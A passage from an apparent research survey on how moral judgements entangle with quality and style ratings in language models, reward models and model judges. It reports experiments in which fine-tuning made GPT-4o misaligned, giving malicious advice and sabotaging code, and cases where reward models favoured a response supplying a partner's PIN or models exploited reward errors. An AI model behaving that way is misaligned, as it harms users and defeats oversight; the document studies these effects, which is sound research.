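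Woodruff's experiment provides some support for the worry about consensus. If training on unpopular tastes makes a model behave badly, its concept of badness may include being unpopular. A commenter on the post proposed testing this with opinions that are unpopular but well meant, such as the view that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. If a misaligned model kept such opinions, that would suggest it had become contrary, whereas dropping them in favour of bad but popular advice would suggest it had become harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be weaker if the learned direction kept tracking considered moral judgement where that judgement conflicts with popularity, including under strong optimisation. Such tests on current models would still not show what a superintelligence would do.

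Their other reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness without acting on it. A little training can make the same model express good values or bad ones, and a model that endorses ethics in one setting may act unethically in another. They think the important thing is whatever determines which persona the model presents. The experiments fit this view fairly well. It took 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o misaligned and only a few hundred to reverse this, so neither state was firmly fixed. Evidence against their view would be a model that kept behaving well despite attempts to train it not to, and did so even in situations very different from its training.

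Cho and colleagues regard entanglement as a fault. They argue that if a model cannot tell a good deed from a good sentence or a valuable object, its decisions involving more than one kind of value may be distorted in ways that are hard to predict. This may matter less in practice for grammar, which Qwen3 32B largely separates from morality in its ratings. But Cho and colleagues found that the price ratings of GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, correlated at 0.46 with people's moral ratings. A stronger objection to treating entanglement as a fault would be evidence that removing the overlap also removes the useful generalisation that Yudkowsky hoped for.

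Researchers could test for this trade-off by reducing the overlap between moral and grammatical value in a model and then repeating the insecure-code and repair experiments. If the effects of harmful and benign training both spread less, the overlap would be a source of both error and useful generalisation. If they spread just as much, developers could remove the overlap without losing the useful generalisation.

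The two positions concern different links, so they are not directly opposed. Yudkowsky's hope depends mostly on links between kinds of conduct, such as not sabotaging a user's code and not giving malicious advice. Cho and colleagues complain that moral content affects judgements to which it is irrelevant. People can be consistently honest and still mark a liar's grammar fairly. Results from Qwen3 32B suggest that a language model's conduct can also be linked in this way while moral content has little effect on its non-moral judgements.

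## How reward models score morality and quality

Cho and colleagues asked general language models to rate morality and grammar separately. An ordinary reward model gives only one overall score, which should reflect both.

Researchers can test a reward model by changing one thing at a time. To test whether form affects moral scores, they can write a safe and an unsafe response in the same clumsy style and check whether the safe one still scores higher. To test whether moral content affects quality scores, they can compare a clear response with a garbled one, first on a harmless subject and then on a harmful one, and check whether the clear response scores higher equally often. Most published studies run simpler tests of which moral options a reward model scores higher or which features of style raise its scores.

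### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models retain some leanings of the language models they are built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each prompt, they recorded the score of every token in the vocabulary as an answer. They looked up words that psychologists had already classified as relating to agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success") or communion (relationships with others, as in "love"). Because each model has its own scale, they compared the words' ranks instead of their raw scores.

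Reward models built from Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built from Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Communion words also outnumbered agency words for Llama-based models, by 3.67 to 2.33.

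Christian and colleagues repeated the test with 2,040 words for five moral concerns. Compared with Llama-based models, Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to "best" questions and lower as answers to "worst" questions. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family ranked them higher for "best" questions also ranked them higher for "worst" questions. Those differences may partly reflect how readily each model produces a word.

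The same split between agency and communion appeared in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, even before instruction training. To test whether preference data would remove it, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs on different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from both families after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other researchers, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text and may have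 preserved its leanings too.

These experiments concern which values a reward model favours. They don't show moral content affecting quality scores, form affecting moral scores, or a bias concerning form. They do make it more plausible that an overlap between moral and grammatical value could survive preference training if it was present beforehand, as it was in the models Cho and colleagues examined. But ordinary preference data might correct an overlap with form sooner than a bias between love and freedom, because people comparing chatbot responses choose between clear and unclear prose much more often than between those two values.

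### Moral choices and benchmark rank

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models on moral and social choices and examined five of the models in detail. They turned existing datasets into pairs of responses. For safety, each of 1,183 prompts came with a safe and an unsafe response. For moral norms, the prompt described a situation and a person's intention. One response described an action that follows a social norm, and the other described an action that breaks it. The researchers left out the sentence stating the norm, so the model had to infer it. For ethical reasoning, some pairs contrasted a reasonable excuse with an unreasonable one.

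The five models ranked the better response higher in 84% to 92% of safety pairs, 88% to 95% of pairs about norms and 70% to 75% of pairs about ethical reasoning. Eurus-RM-7B was the best on norms and the worst on safety, so doing well on one kind of moral choice doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

The lower scores for ethical reasoning came partly from the prompt format. The original prompt asked the same question whatever the pair was about. In one subset, the correct answer was the more pleasant of two situations. The largest model, INF-ORM-70B, chose it 41.7% of the time with the original prompt and 69.3% of the time when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. On everyday moral judgements, a prompt with clear instructions raised the model's accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%. A reward model scores text as a response to a prompt, so the score may reveal little about morality or grammar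 unless the prompt makes them relevant.

A model's rank on a standard benchmark predicted some of these results. Across 24 models, RewardBench score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, norms and ethical reasoning. But without the 11 models trained by direct preference optimisation, which have only an implicit reward, the correlation fell to 0.48 and was no longer statistically significant. A correlation across models also can't show that moral and quality judgements are entangled within a single model, because stronger models may simply be better at both.

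The relationship between a model's ranking and its social bias depended on the group concerned. Higher-ranked models more often scored a sentence that contradicts a racial or religious stereotype above one that repeats it, with correlations of 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion. The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models that share a base model. As with agency and communion, the base model seems to matter a great deal.

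An average over all stereotypes can hide these differences. Here are the results for Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model built on Llama, with the published log-odds converted to percentages.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Sentence against the stereotype scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

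The total of 49% looks neutral, but only because the biases cancel out.

Two tests of gender bias can also disagree about the same model. When only the pronoun changed, ArmoRM-8B scored the female version of a sentence above the male version 51% of the time. In the stereotype pairs, it scored the sentence with the gender stereotype higher 67% of the time, the strongest such bias of the five models. The results probably differ because the tests vary different things. A model might score "he" and "she" alike in a sentence about an engineer, yet score a story about a timid girl above one about a bold girl.

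One of these comparisons comes close to showing that moral content affects a quality score. It pairs a stereotyped sentence that sensibly continues a passage with a sentence unrelated to the passage. Four of the five models scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 87% to 95% of pairs, but InternLM2-7B scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56%. Across 16 dedicated reward models, those that most avoided stereotypes also tended to give less credit for relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

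Moral disapproval may be overriding a judgement of relevance here, but the evidence is weak. InternLM2-7B also scored irrelevant sentences slightly above relevant ones that contradicted the stereotype, so part of the problem was that it was generally insensitive to relevance. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it scored the irrelevant sentence higher in only about 13% of pairs. An overall score also combines morality and relevance, so a heavy penalty for a stereotype may be a questionable trade-off rather than a mistake about relevance.

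### When dialect changes a safety choice

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether form affects moral scores. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and responses into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Because both responses were in the same dialect, the dialect should not have favored either one.

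All 17 reward models became less accurate, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the reversed choices concerned safety. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored a response that supplied a PIN higher in the translated version. Another model switched from a cautious response to an eager one when a request for help interpreting blood tests was translated.

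In these examples, changing the form altered a moral choice. However, they are selected cases, and the four-point average covers helpfulness as well as safety, so it doesn't isolate the effect on moral scores. Unfamiliarity with the dialect could also explain the reversals, without the models linking good form with good conduct. Preference data contain little African American Language, and a model that has trouble with a dialect would make more errors of every kind.

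Mire and colleagues also compared each response with its own translation, which tests only for bias about linguistic form. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, they scored replies in mainstream English higher. But results were mixed for 2,365 human-written texts, mostly tweets, with human translations into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the originals higher and two showed no significant difference. The machine translations in the first comparison may sound unnatural, which could explain part of the penalty for African American Language. The tweets, however, had no prompts and hardly resemble chatbot responses.

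### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Reward models also favour some features of style more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original, so that both would contain any accidental effects of rewriting. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

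The four reward models in the study were all trained on the same preference dataset. On average across the features, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 13% for list formatting, because people liked lists too. Some of the disagreement may be minor, since the judges could declare a tie, and the formula counts a tie as an error whenever the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher.

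The training data explain part of the bias. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two responses contained a list, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred it just 54.4% of the time, yet the trained models favoured jargon far more than people did. Either training amplified a weak pattern or some of the models' preference for jargon came from elsewhere, such as the base model.

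Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the bias with counterfactual data, meaning extra examples that show what a response would look like with one feature changed. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote only the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward model to rank the chosen response higher. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons so that the model wasn't trained only on artificial ones.

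| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. Disagreement rose for lists and flattery because the original models had not favoured these features more than people did, and the extra training made them favour these features too little.

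This overcorrection occurs because the response with the added feature always loses, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature, whereas random ties would teach it to ignore the feature. The losing response was also the worse of the two before rewriting, so a reward model that detects the original difference in quality can rank many of these pairs correctly without changing how it treats jargon. Adding jargon to the *chosen* response in some pairs, and keeping that response preferred, would give more balanced evidence.

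For four of the features, the study shows only a stylistic bias. Flattery is a borderline case because insincere praise is also a moral fault. The study doesn't test whether these features make a harmful response seem more moral, or whether moral content changes how much weight the features get.

### Unpleasant pictures

Reward models for images can score a picture lower for content the user requested. This is a closer parallel to moral content lowering a quality score, although the content here isn't moral. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for pictures with deliberately harsh lighting, clashing colours, blur or negative emotions. They then gave reward models the same request and two pictures, one that matched it and one made from an ordinary prompt. HPSv3, a recent reward model for image quality, scored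 the matching picture higher only 38.1% of the time. BLIP-L, an older model that measures how well a picture fits a text and wasn't trained on preferences, did so 96.5% of the time. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model that agreed well with human raters.

They also edited happy pictures to make the people in them look angry, afraid or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. When the request described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the correct picture higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. Unpleasant content lowered a picture's score even when it was exactly what the user had asked for, and difficulty recognising the emotion was evidently not the cause.

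HPSv3's developers built it to find pictures that people generally like, so a low score may be correct for that purpose. The score becomes a mistake when someone uses it to measure whether a picture follows instructions. Different ratings of images are also not always entangled in this way. In the training data of *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), aesthetic scores had almost no correlation with general human preference (0.01) or with how well the picture fitted its caption (−0.07).

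### Styles of refusal

A refusal has a style as well as a moral purpose. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to play users with innocent or malicious motives and rate responses to 20 queries, producing 3,840 evaluations. The responses ranged from flat refusal to full compliance. "Partial compliance" fell in between, giving general information without usable details and without saying that anything was left out.

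People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing malicious users. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance best, and it reduced their positive impressions less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Five reward models and GPT-4o prompted as a judge often scored partial compliance lowest. When the query came with a malicious motive, several of them scored the flat refusal highest.

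A low score for partial compliance could reflect how much information the response provides or how open it is about refusing, so the gap doesn't show that the reward models confuse style with morality. Openness matters morally, and a reward model might be right to mark down a disguised refusal even though users liked it. The users' preference for helping malicious people is also a poor moral standard.

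Style most clearly affected people. How a response handled a request strongly predicted what participants thought was ethical for the model to do, even after Zheng and colleagues accounted for the motive. This is related to form affecting moral judgement but isn't a pure case, because deciding whether to refuse is itself a moral choice.

The finding may also be compatible with reward models' tendency to score vague responses highly, even though partial compliance is deliberately vague. The vague responses in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study made many broad claims about scientific questions that deserved full answers. A reward model may favour such breadth without favouring a vague answer to a risky request.

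### Separate scores for separate criteria

One remedy is to score different qualities separately. In 2023 Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety for Llama 2. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method from 2023, Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness rewards from safety costs and balances them through constrained optimisation. The approach is still in use. For example, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains a small Qwen model with a helpfulness reward and a separate harmlessness cost.

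Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account, and two reward models give the following scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gives working instructions | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Declines and suggests talking to the neighbour | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With weights of 0.5 on both helpfulness and safety, the instructions score −0.5 and the refusal scores 1.25. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the instructions score 1.5 and the refusal scores 0.65. Which response scores higher depends on the weights, and separate scores let a developer see and change them.

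Constrained optimisation sets a limit on harm instead of using fixed weights. A common method is to maximise helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times safety, and to raise $\lambda$ during training whenever the model's responses exceed the limit. In the example, the instructions score $2 - 3\lambda$ and the refusal scores $0.5 + 2\lambda$, so the refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ is above 0.3.

Many current systems use one network with several outputs. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compares several designs for reward models that score responses to text and images. One has an output for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a final stage combines them into an overall score. Training first fits the two outputs, then freezes everything except the final stage while fitting that stage, so learning the trade-off can't distort the separate scores. A model trained against a single-output version gave the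 same stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests.

Other systems use a rubric, a list of criteria whose weights can vary by prompt. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises simple weighted sums for treating these criteria as independent. For instance, a response that clearly explains the wrong dose of a medicine shouldn't earn much credit for clarity. Removing every correlation between criteria would therefore remove some legitimate ones.

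Separate outputs do not guarantee separate judgements. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a typical design, in which the score for attribute $k$ is

$$r_k = w_k \cdot f(x)$$

Every attribute uses the same features $f(x)$, and only the weights $w_k$ differ. If the features for clarity also respond to moral content, the clarity score will too. Training might adjust the weights to cancel this out, but experiments by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that this requires training data with varied combinations, such as clear harmful responses and unclear harmless ones.

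The effect on a combined score can be large. Let $m$ be a response's true morality and $q$ its true quality, uncorrelated and each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the morality output is correct, but the quality output is $0.8q + 0.6m$, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The two outputs then correlate at 0.6. Adding them with equal weights gives

$$m + (0.8q + 0.6m) = 1.6m + 0.8q$$

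Morality now counts twice as much as quality, although the developer intended them to count equally.

Checking only the outputs would miss this. *MER-R1* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition, derives that when two standardised scores with correlation $\rho$ are added, each correlates with the total at $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. With $\rho = 0.6$, both outputs correlate with the total at 0.89, so they look balanced. But the total correlates at 0.89 with true morality and only 0.45 with true quality.

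Subtracting 0.6 times the morality score from the quality score could repair the example, leaving $0.8q$. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a related proposal to decorrelate rewards, because adding correlated scores loses independent information. But a correlation between two outputs doesn't show whether either is wrong, or which one. If honest responses in the data are more useful, removing the correlation discards a real relationship. An orthogonal stimulus set avoids this problem.

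In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, then identified the neurons that promoted each objective. Neurons that promoted one objective often suppressed the other. A substantial fraction served both, and these had a disproportionate influence on the scores. In such a model, content that raises the harmlessness score could lower the helpfulness score even when it makes the response no less helpful.

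Weaker evidence comes from *reward-lens* (2026), which traces a score back to parts of the network. In both Skywork-8B and ArmoRM-8B, the same final component was among the ten largest contributors to helpfulness, safety and correctness judgements in at least 192 of 200 pairs. But a single component can carry many features, so judgements that share one don't necessarily influence each other.

Researchers could test directly for value entanglement using a reward model that scores morality and writing quality separately. They could give it the 68 sentences from Cho and colleagues, with a prompt that makes both morality and writing quality relevant, and check whether its writing quality score follows moral content more closely than people's grammar ratings do. None of the reward model experiments described here made that comparison.

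## Model ratings as stand-ins for human judgement

A model judge can rate morality and grammar separately, and it costs much less than a panel of people. Researchers and developers therefore use model ratings in place of human ones, but the requirements for these ratings differ by purpose.

If a psychologist uses model ratings to find out what people think of an act, the average rating must match the study population's average in absolute terms. If the study is about disagreement, the spread of the ratings must match too.

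If a developer uses a judge to rank the outputs of several systems, marking every output two points too low doesn't change the ranking, because the two points cancel out in each comparison. Errors that favour one system over another can change it.

Ratings can also serve as a training reward. Again, only differences between ratings matter, but training pushes the model toward responses that score well, including some unlike any that people used to check the judge. A rating error that is rare on ordinary text can become common once a model is rewarded for exploiting it.

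### The case for substitution

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from five published papers. The acts described ranged from shouting at a waiter to rescuing a person from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In one of the five datasets, the researchers also compared the model's ratings with those of men, women and different age groups, and each correlation was above 0.93.

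Moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because, as Dillion and colleagues point out, they depend heavily on features that a text states openly, such as an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5's ratings matched people's less closely where intuitions compete. People rated it wrong for coaches to root for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

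The researchers call their finding "just one anecdote" and recommend models mainly for trying out hypotheses, testing draft questions and checking results already collected from people. They add that a model can act as only one participant, because it tends to reduce many people's views to a single typical opinion.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, reply that human subjects are indispensable in several ways. One argument is that researchers would need to check even a nearly perfect simulation against human data, and could then use that data instead. This is a good objection if the check has to be as large as the study, but a weaker one if a few human ratings can correct many model ratings, which is sometimes possible.

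### Reworded scenarios

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the high correlation depended on familiar wording. For 30 of the 464 scenarios, they wrote a second version that looked similar but meant something different, sometimes by changing a single letter. The table gives average ratings for eight pairs, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

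| Original and reworded act | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closes the lift before an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito gets in | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Pays debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| Stops his wife from leaving home / leaving earth | −3.00 / −0.06 | −3.98 / −3.67 |
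| Takes in a sister's children because she is very unwell / too lenient | 3.40 / 1.90 | 3.89 / 3.77 |
| Turns down a job with a maker of weapons / cancer treatments on principle | 2.40 / 1.42 | 3.86 / 3.79 |
| Breaks / takes a wounded fighter's hand to gain information | −2.30 / −1.16 | −3.94 / −2.59 |
| Copies a classmate's exam answers / notes about the exam | −2.24 / −1.27 | −3.80 / −2.37 |

Across these eight pairs, rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.2 points and the model's by 0.5. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's fell from 0.99 to 0.43. Eight items are too few for a precise figure, but they show how agreement can depend on which items are chosen.

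Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning. The last two rows don't fit this well, because the model's ratings moved further than people's did. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might account for the mosquito. However, the researchers found notable discrepancies even in Centaur, a larger model fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They recommend checking a model against people for every new application, which is sensible whatever the cause of the errors.

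The spread of the ratings also differed. People's ratings of shaving the elder had a standard deviation of 2.26, so people disagreed widely around the average of 0.48. The model's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.17. A psychologist who relied on the model's ratings would get the average wrong and miss the disagreement.

### What a high correlation leaves out

A correlation of 0.95 between model and human ratings across very varied scenarios is weak evidence that the model matches people's finer distinctions. Suppose a new study covers only minor offences, so that the standard deviation of people's ratings is 30% of what it was, while the model's errors stay the same size. The correlation would then fall to about 0.67.

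A high correlation also doesn't rule out entanglement. If a model's grammar ratings correlate at 0.95 with people's, they can still correlate at up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2}$, or about 0.31, with something uncorrelated with people's grammar ratings. In Cho and colleagues' data, the grammar ratings of Alibaba's large model Qwen3 235B correlated at 0.95 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.17 with people's moral ratings.

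The two human ratings correlated at 0.05, so a little of that 0.17 is legitimate. A regression slope removes this part. With $y$ for the model's grammar rating, $g$ for human grammar and $m$ for human morality, the standardised slope for morality is

$$\beta_m = \frac{r_{ym} - r_{yg}\,r_{gm}}{1 - r_{gm}^2} = \frac{0.17 - 0.95 \times 0.05}{1 - 0.05^2} \approx 0.12$$

This slope is how many standard deviations the model's grammar rating rises when morality rises by one standard deviation and grammar stays the same. If half the acts in a set were equally good and the other half equally bad, the two halves would be two standard deviations apart. The table therefore shows the effect of a two-standard-deviation difference in morality, alongside the figures for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Cho and colleagues report the correlations but not the slopes.

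| | Qwen3 235B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human grammar ratings | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human moral ratings | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Moral slope | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Shift in grammar rating for two standard deviations of morality | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Improvement in grammar that would offset it | 0.26 | 1.19 |

A sentence about a crime would need grammar more than one standard deviation better than a sentence about a good deed to get the same rating from Qwen2.5 7B. The effect in Qwen3 235B is much smaller. With 68 sentences, a correlation of 0.17 could easily be chance, but the slope of 0.12 has a standard error of only about 0.04 because the calculation accounts for grammar. That standard error is probably too low, since the sentences describe only 17 different acts.

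Whether a moral slope matters depends on what one compares. With $\beta_g$ for the slope on grammar, the expected difference between a judge's ratings of texts A and B is

$$\beta_g\,(g_A - g_B) + \beta_m\,(m_A - m_B)$$

If two systems summarise the same court reports, their summaries describe the same crimes, so the moral term is about zero. Even Qwen2.5 7B can then compare their grammar without a moral bias. Moral differences unrelated to the comparison, such as those between randomly chosen reports, only add noise that averages out over many texts.

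The effect of morality on a judge's ratings doesn't cancel out when one system complies with harmful requests and the other declines them, or when a developer trains a model on moral preferences and then uses an entangled judge to check whether its writing has improved. If the responses became one standard deviation more moral while their grammar stayed the same, Qwen2.5 7B would rate the grammar 0.42 standard deviations higher. The developer might conclude that moral training had improved the writing, when only the content had changed. Collecting more responses wouldn't help, because the bias is the same in each.

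This problem doesn't arise when a model rates the same sentences before and after its own training, because any entanglement it had at the start cancels out when the two sets of ratings are compared.

### Model judges as essay graders

Researchers in education have studied the errors of human raters for about a century. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied these researchers' methods to 12 models from four providers, with the hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. The models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria, and all but one also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had rated independently. Every model scored each essay at least three times.

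The largest differences were in severity, a rater's general tendency to give low or high scores. On the Brazilian scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet the correlations with the reference scores were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models. Correlations don't measure severity, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged.

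Severity varied far more among the models than among trained human raters. In each set of English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33%. The gap between the extremes of 11 models will naturally be larger than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were still 8 to 15 times as large for the models.

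Severity matters most when a score has a fixed meaning. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their reference scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. The same severity would do no damage if Nova Lite only ranked the essays, or if training used only the differences between its scores as a reward.

Each model's scores were quite consistent when it scored the same essay more than once. For nine of the 12 models, a single score per essay had a dependability of at least 0.80, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores. The other three reached that level when Sunkavalli averaged two scores. But repeatable scores can still be wrong, and when compared with the trained human raters' scores, even the best model had smaller errors than a second human rater on only one of four sets of English essays.

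Sunkavalli measured halo by estimating each essay's quality and each judge's severity, then checking whether the judge's remaining deviations on different criteria rose and fell together. When models and trained people scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the models showed less halo. A first comparison had suggested that models show at least as much halo as people, but the models had scored Brazilian essays and the people had scored English ones.

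| English essay set | Halo in models (median) | Halo in the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when the calculation included only people, so the measure depends heavily on the method. The audit also measures halo between essay criteria, not the effect of moral content on form. But it suggests that a model can be more entangled than people in one respect without being more prone to halo in general.

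Model judges also become harsher or more lenient when their developers update them, as happened in all five version changes in the audit. Scores fell by an average of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 points between two versions of Nova Lite. A school that switched versions between two terms could mistake such a shift for a change in its pupils' writing. During the study, one provider also withdrew access to an older model, so that model's English scores are missing.

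The audit used a single platform, and the models gave scores without reasoning first. Models that write out their reasoning before scoring might behave differently.

### Victims and prestigious defendants

Model ratings can be more biased than human ratings in one respect and less biased in another. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models short stories that differed in one detail and compared the results with earlier findings about people.

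In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The classmate's behaviour is no evidence about Lucia's character, but people tend to see victims as more moral. In the human benchmark, people rated victims 0.5 points higher than non-victims on a nine-point scale of moral character. The models rated them between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) higher.

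Prestige generally affected the models' judgements less than people's. In the human benchmark, courts awarded three times as much compensation against prestigious companies as against ordinary ones. Four of the models awarded about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human figure. When an expert witness came from Ohio State instead of Yale, people rated a death sentence 1.5 points more likely on a ten-point scale, while the models' ratings rose by 0.1 to 0.6 points. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence about a year longer than it gave a receptionist, while the gap in the human benchmark was eight months. The other models that answered gave the two similar sentences.

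Liu also reports that no model rated an assault victim lower for having first consented to intimacy and then withdrawn consent, although people do. But only two of the models gave usable ratings for both kinds of victim, and both gave the maximum of 9.0 each time, so their ratings can't show a slight difference in how they evaluate the two victims.

The study is small, with about ten valid answers per question, and its human benchmarks come from experiments that used different stories. Higher compensation from a prestigious company may also be defensible if the company is richer and a small award wouldn't deter it. Still, the mixed results suggest that researchers can't assume a model's bias on one attribute applies to another.

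### Rewarding arguments that a model finds good

A model judge that agrees well with people may still not be good enough to supply a training reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They hoped that rewarding a model for arguing well would make it better at judging moral questions.

In one study, researchers extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that no action could fulfil both duties in a dilemma. A small Gemma 4 model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from an assigned moral theory such as utilitarianism. The same model compared the argument quality of every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed with the order. Answers that won more comparisons earned higher rewards.

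Before training, the researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. When it picked the same argument whichever was shown first, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 55% where people had a slight preference and 93% where they had a strong one. The judge left about a third of the pairs undecided, mostly because its choice changed with the order. A larger Gemma 4 model left 11% undecided and agreed with people on 80.4% of the rest. The larger model probably decided harder pairs, so the small gap in agreement may understate how much better it is.

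Training made the model more decisive, but its moral judgement didn't improve.

| Test of moral judgement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

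The researchers conclude that a judgement can be consistent without being valid. For example, a rule that always favours the option with more letters would give the same verdict when the options swapped places, but it would have nothing to do with morality. A valid judgement must also hold up when a user supplies misleading premises, and it must be correct where there is a right answer.

They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt. This explanation fits a test without any training, in which four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced order-dependent verdicts to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

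Of the stylistic features that changed consistently, the judge's reward most strongly favoured words such as "must" and "should". Training made the model more consistent about dilemmas but less consistent as a judge of arguments. It now left 47% of human-written argument pairs undecided, though when it did decide, it agreed with people about as often as before.

The experiment provides some evidence that training with a largely non-moral reward affects moral judgement, the reverse of the usual question of whether moral training affects form. However, none of the runs used a different kind of reward on the same dilemmas, so the change might not be specific to argument quality. The researchers trained one small model, once per configuration, and no people rated the arguments it wrote after training. The fable test also assumes that each fable has a single correct moral.

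### When people change their minds

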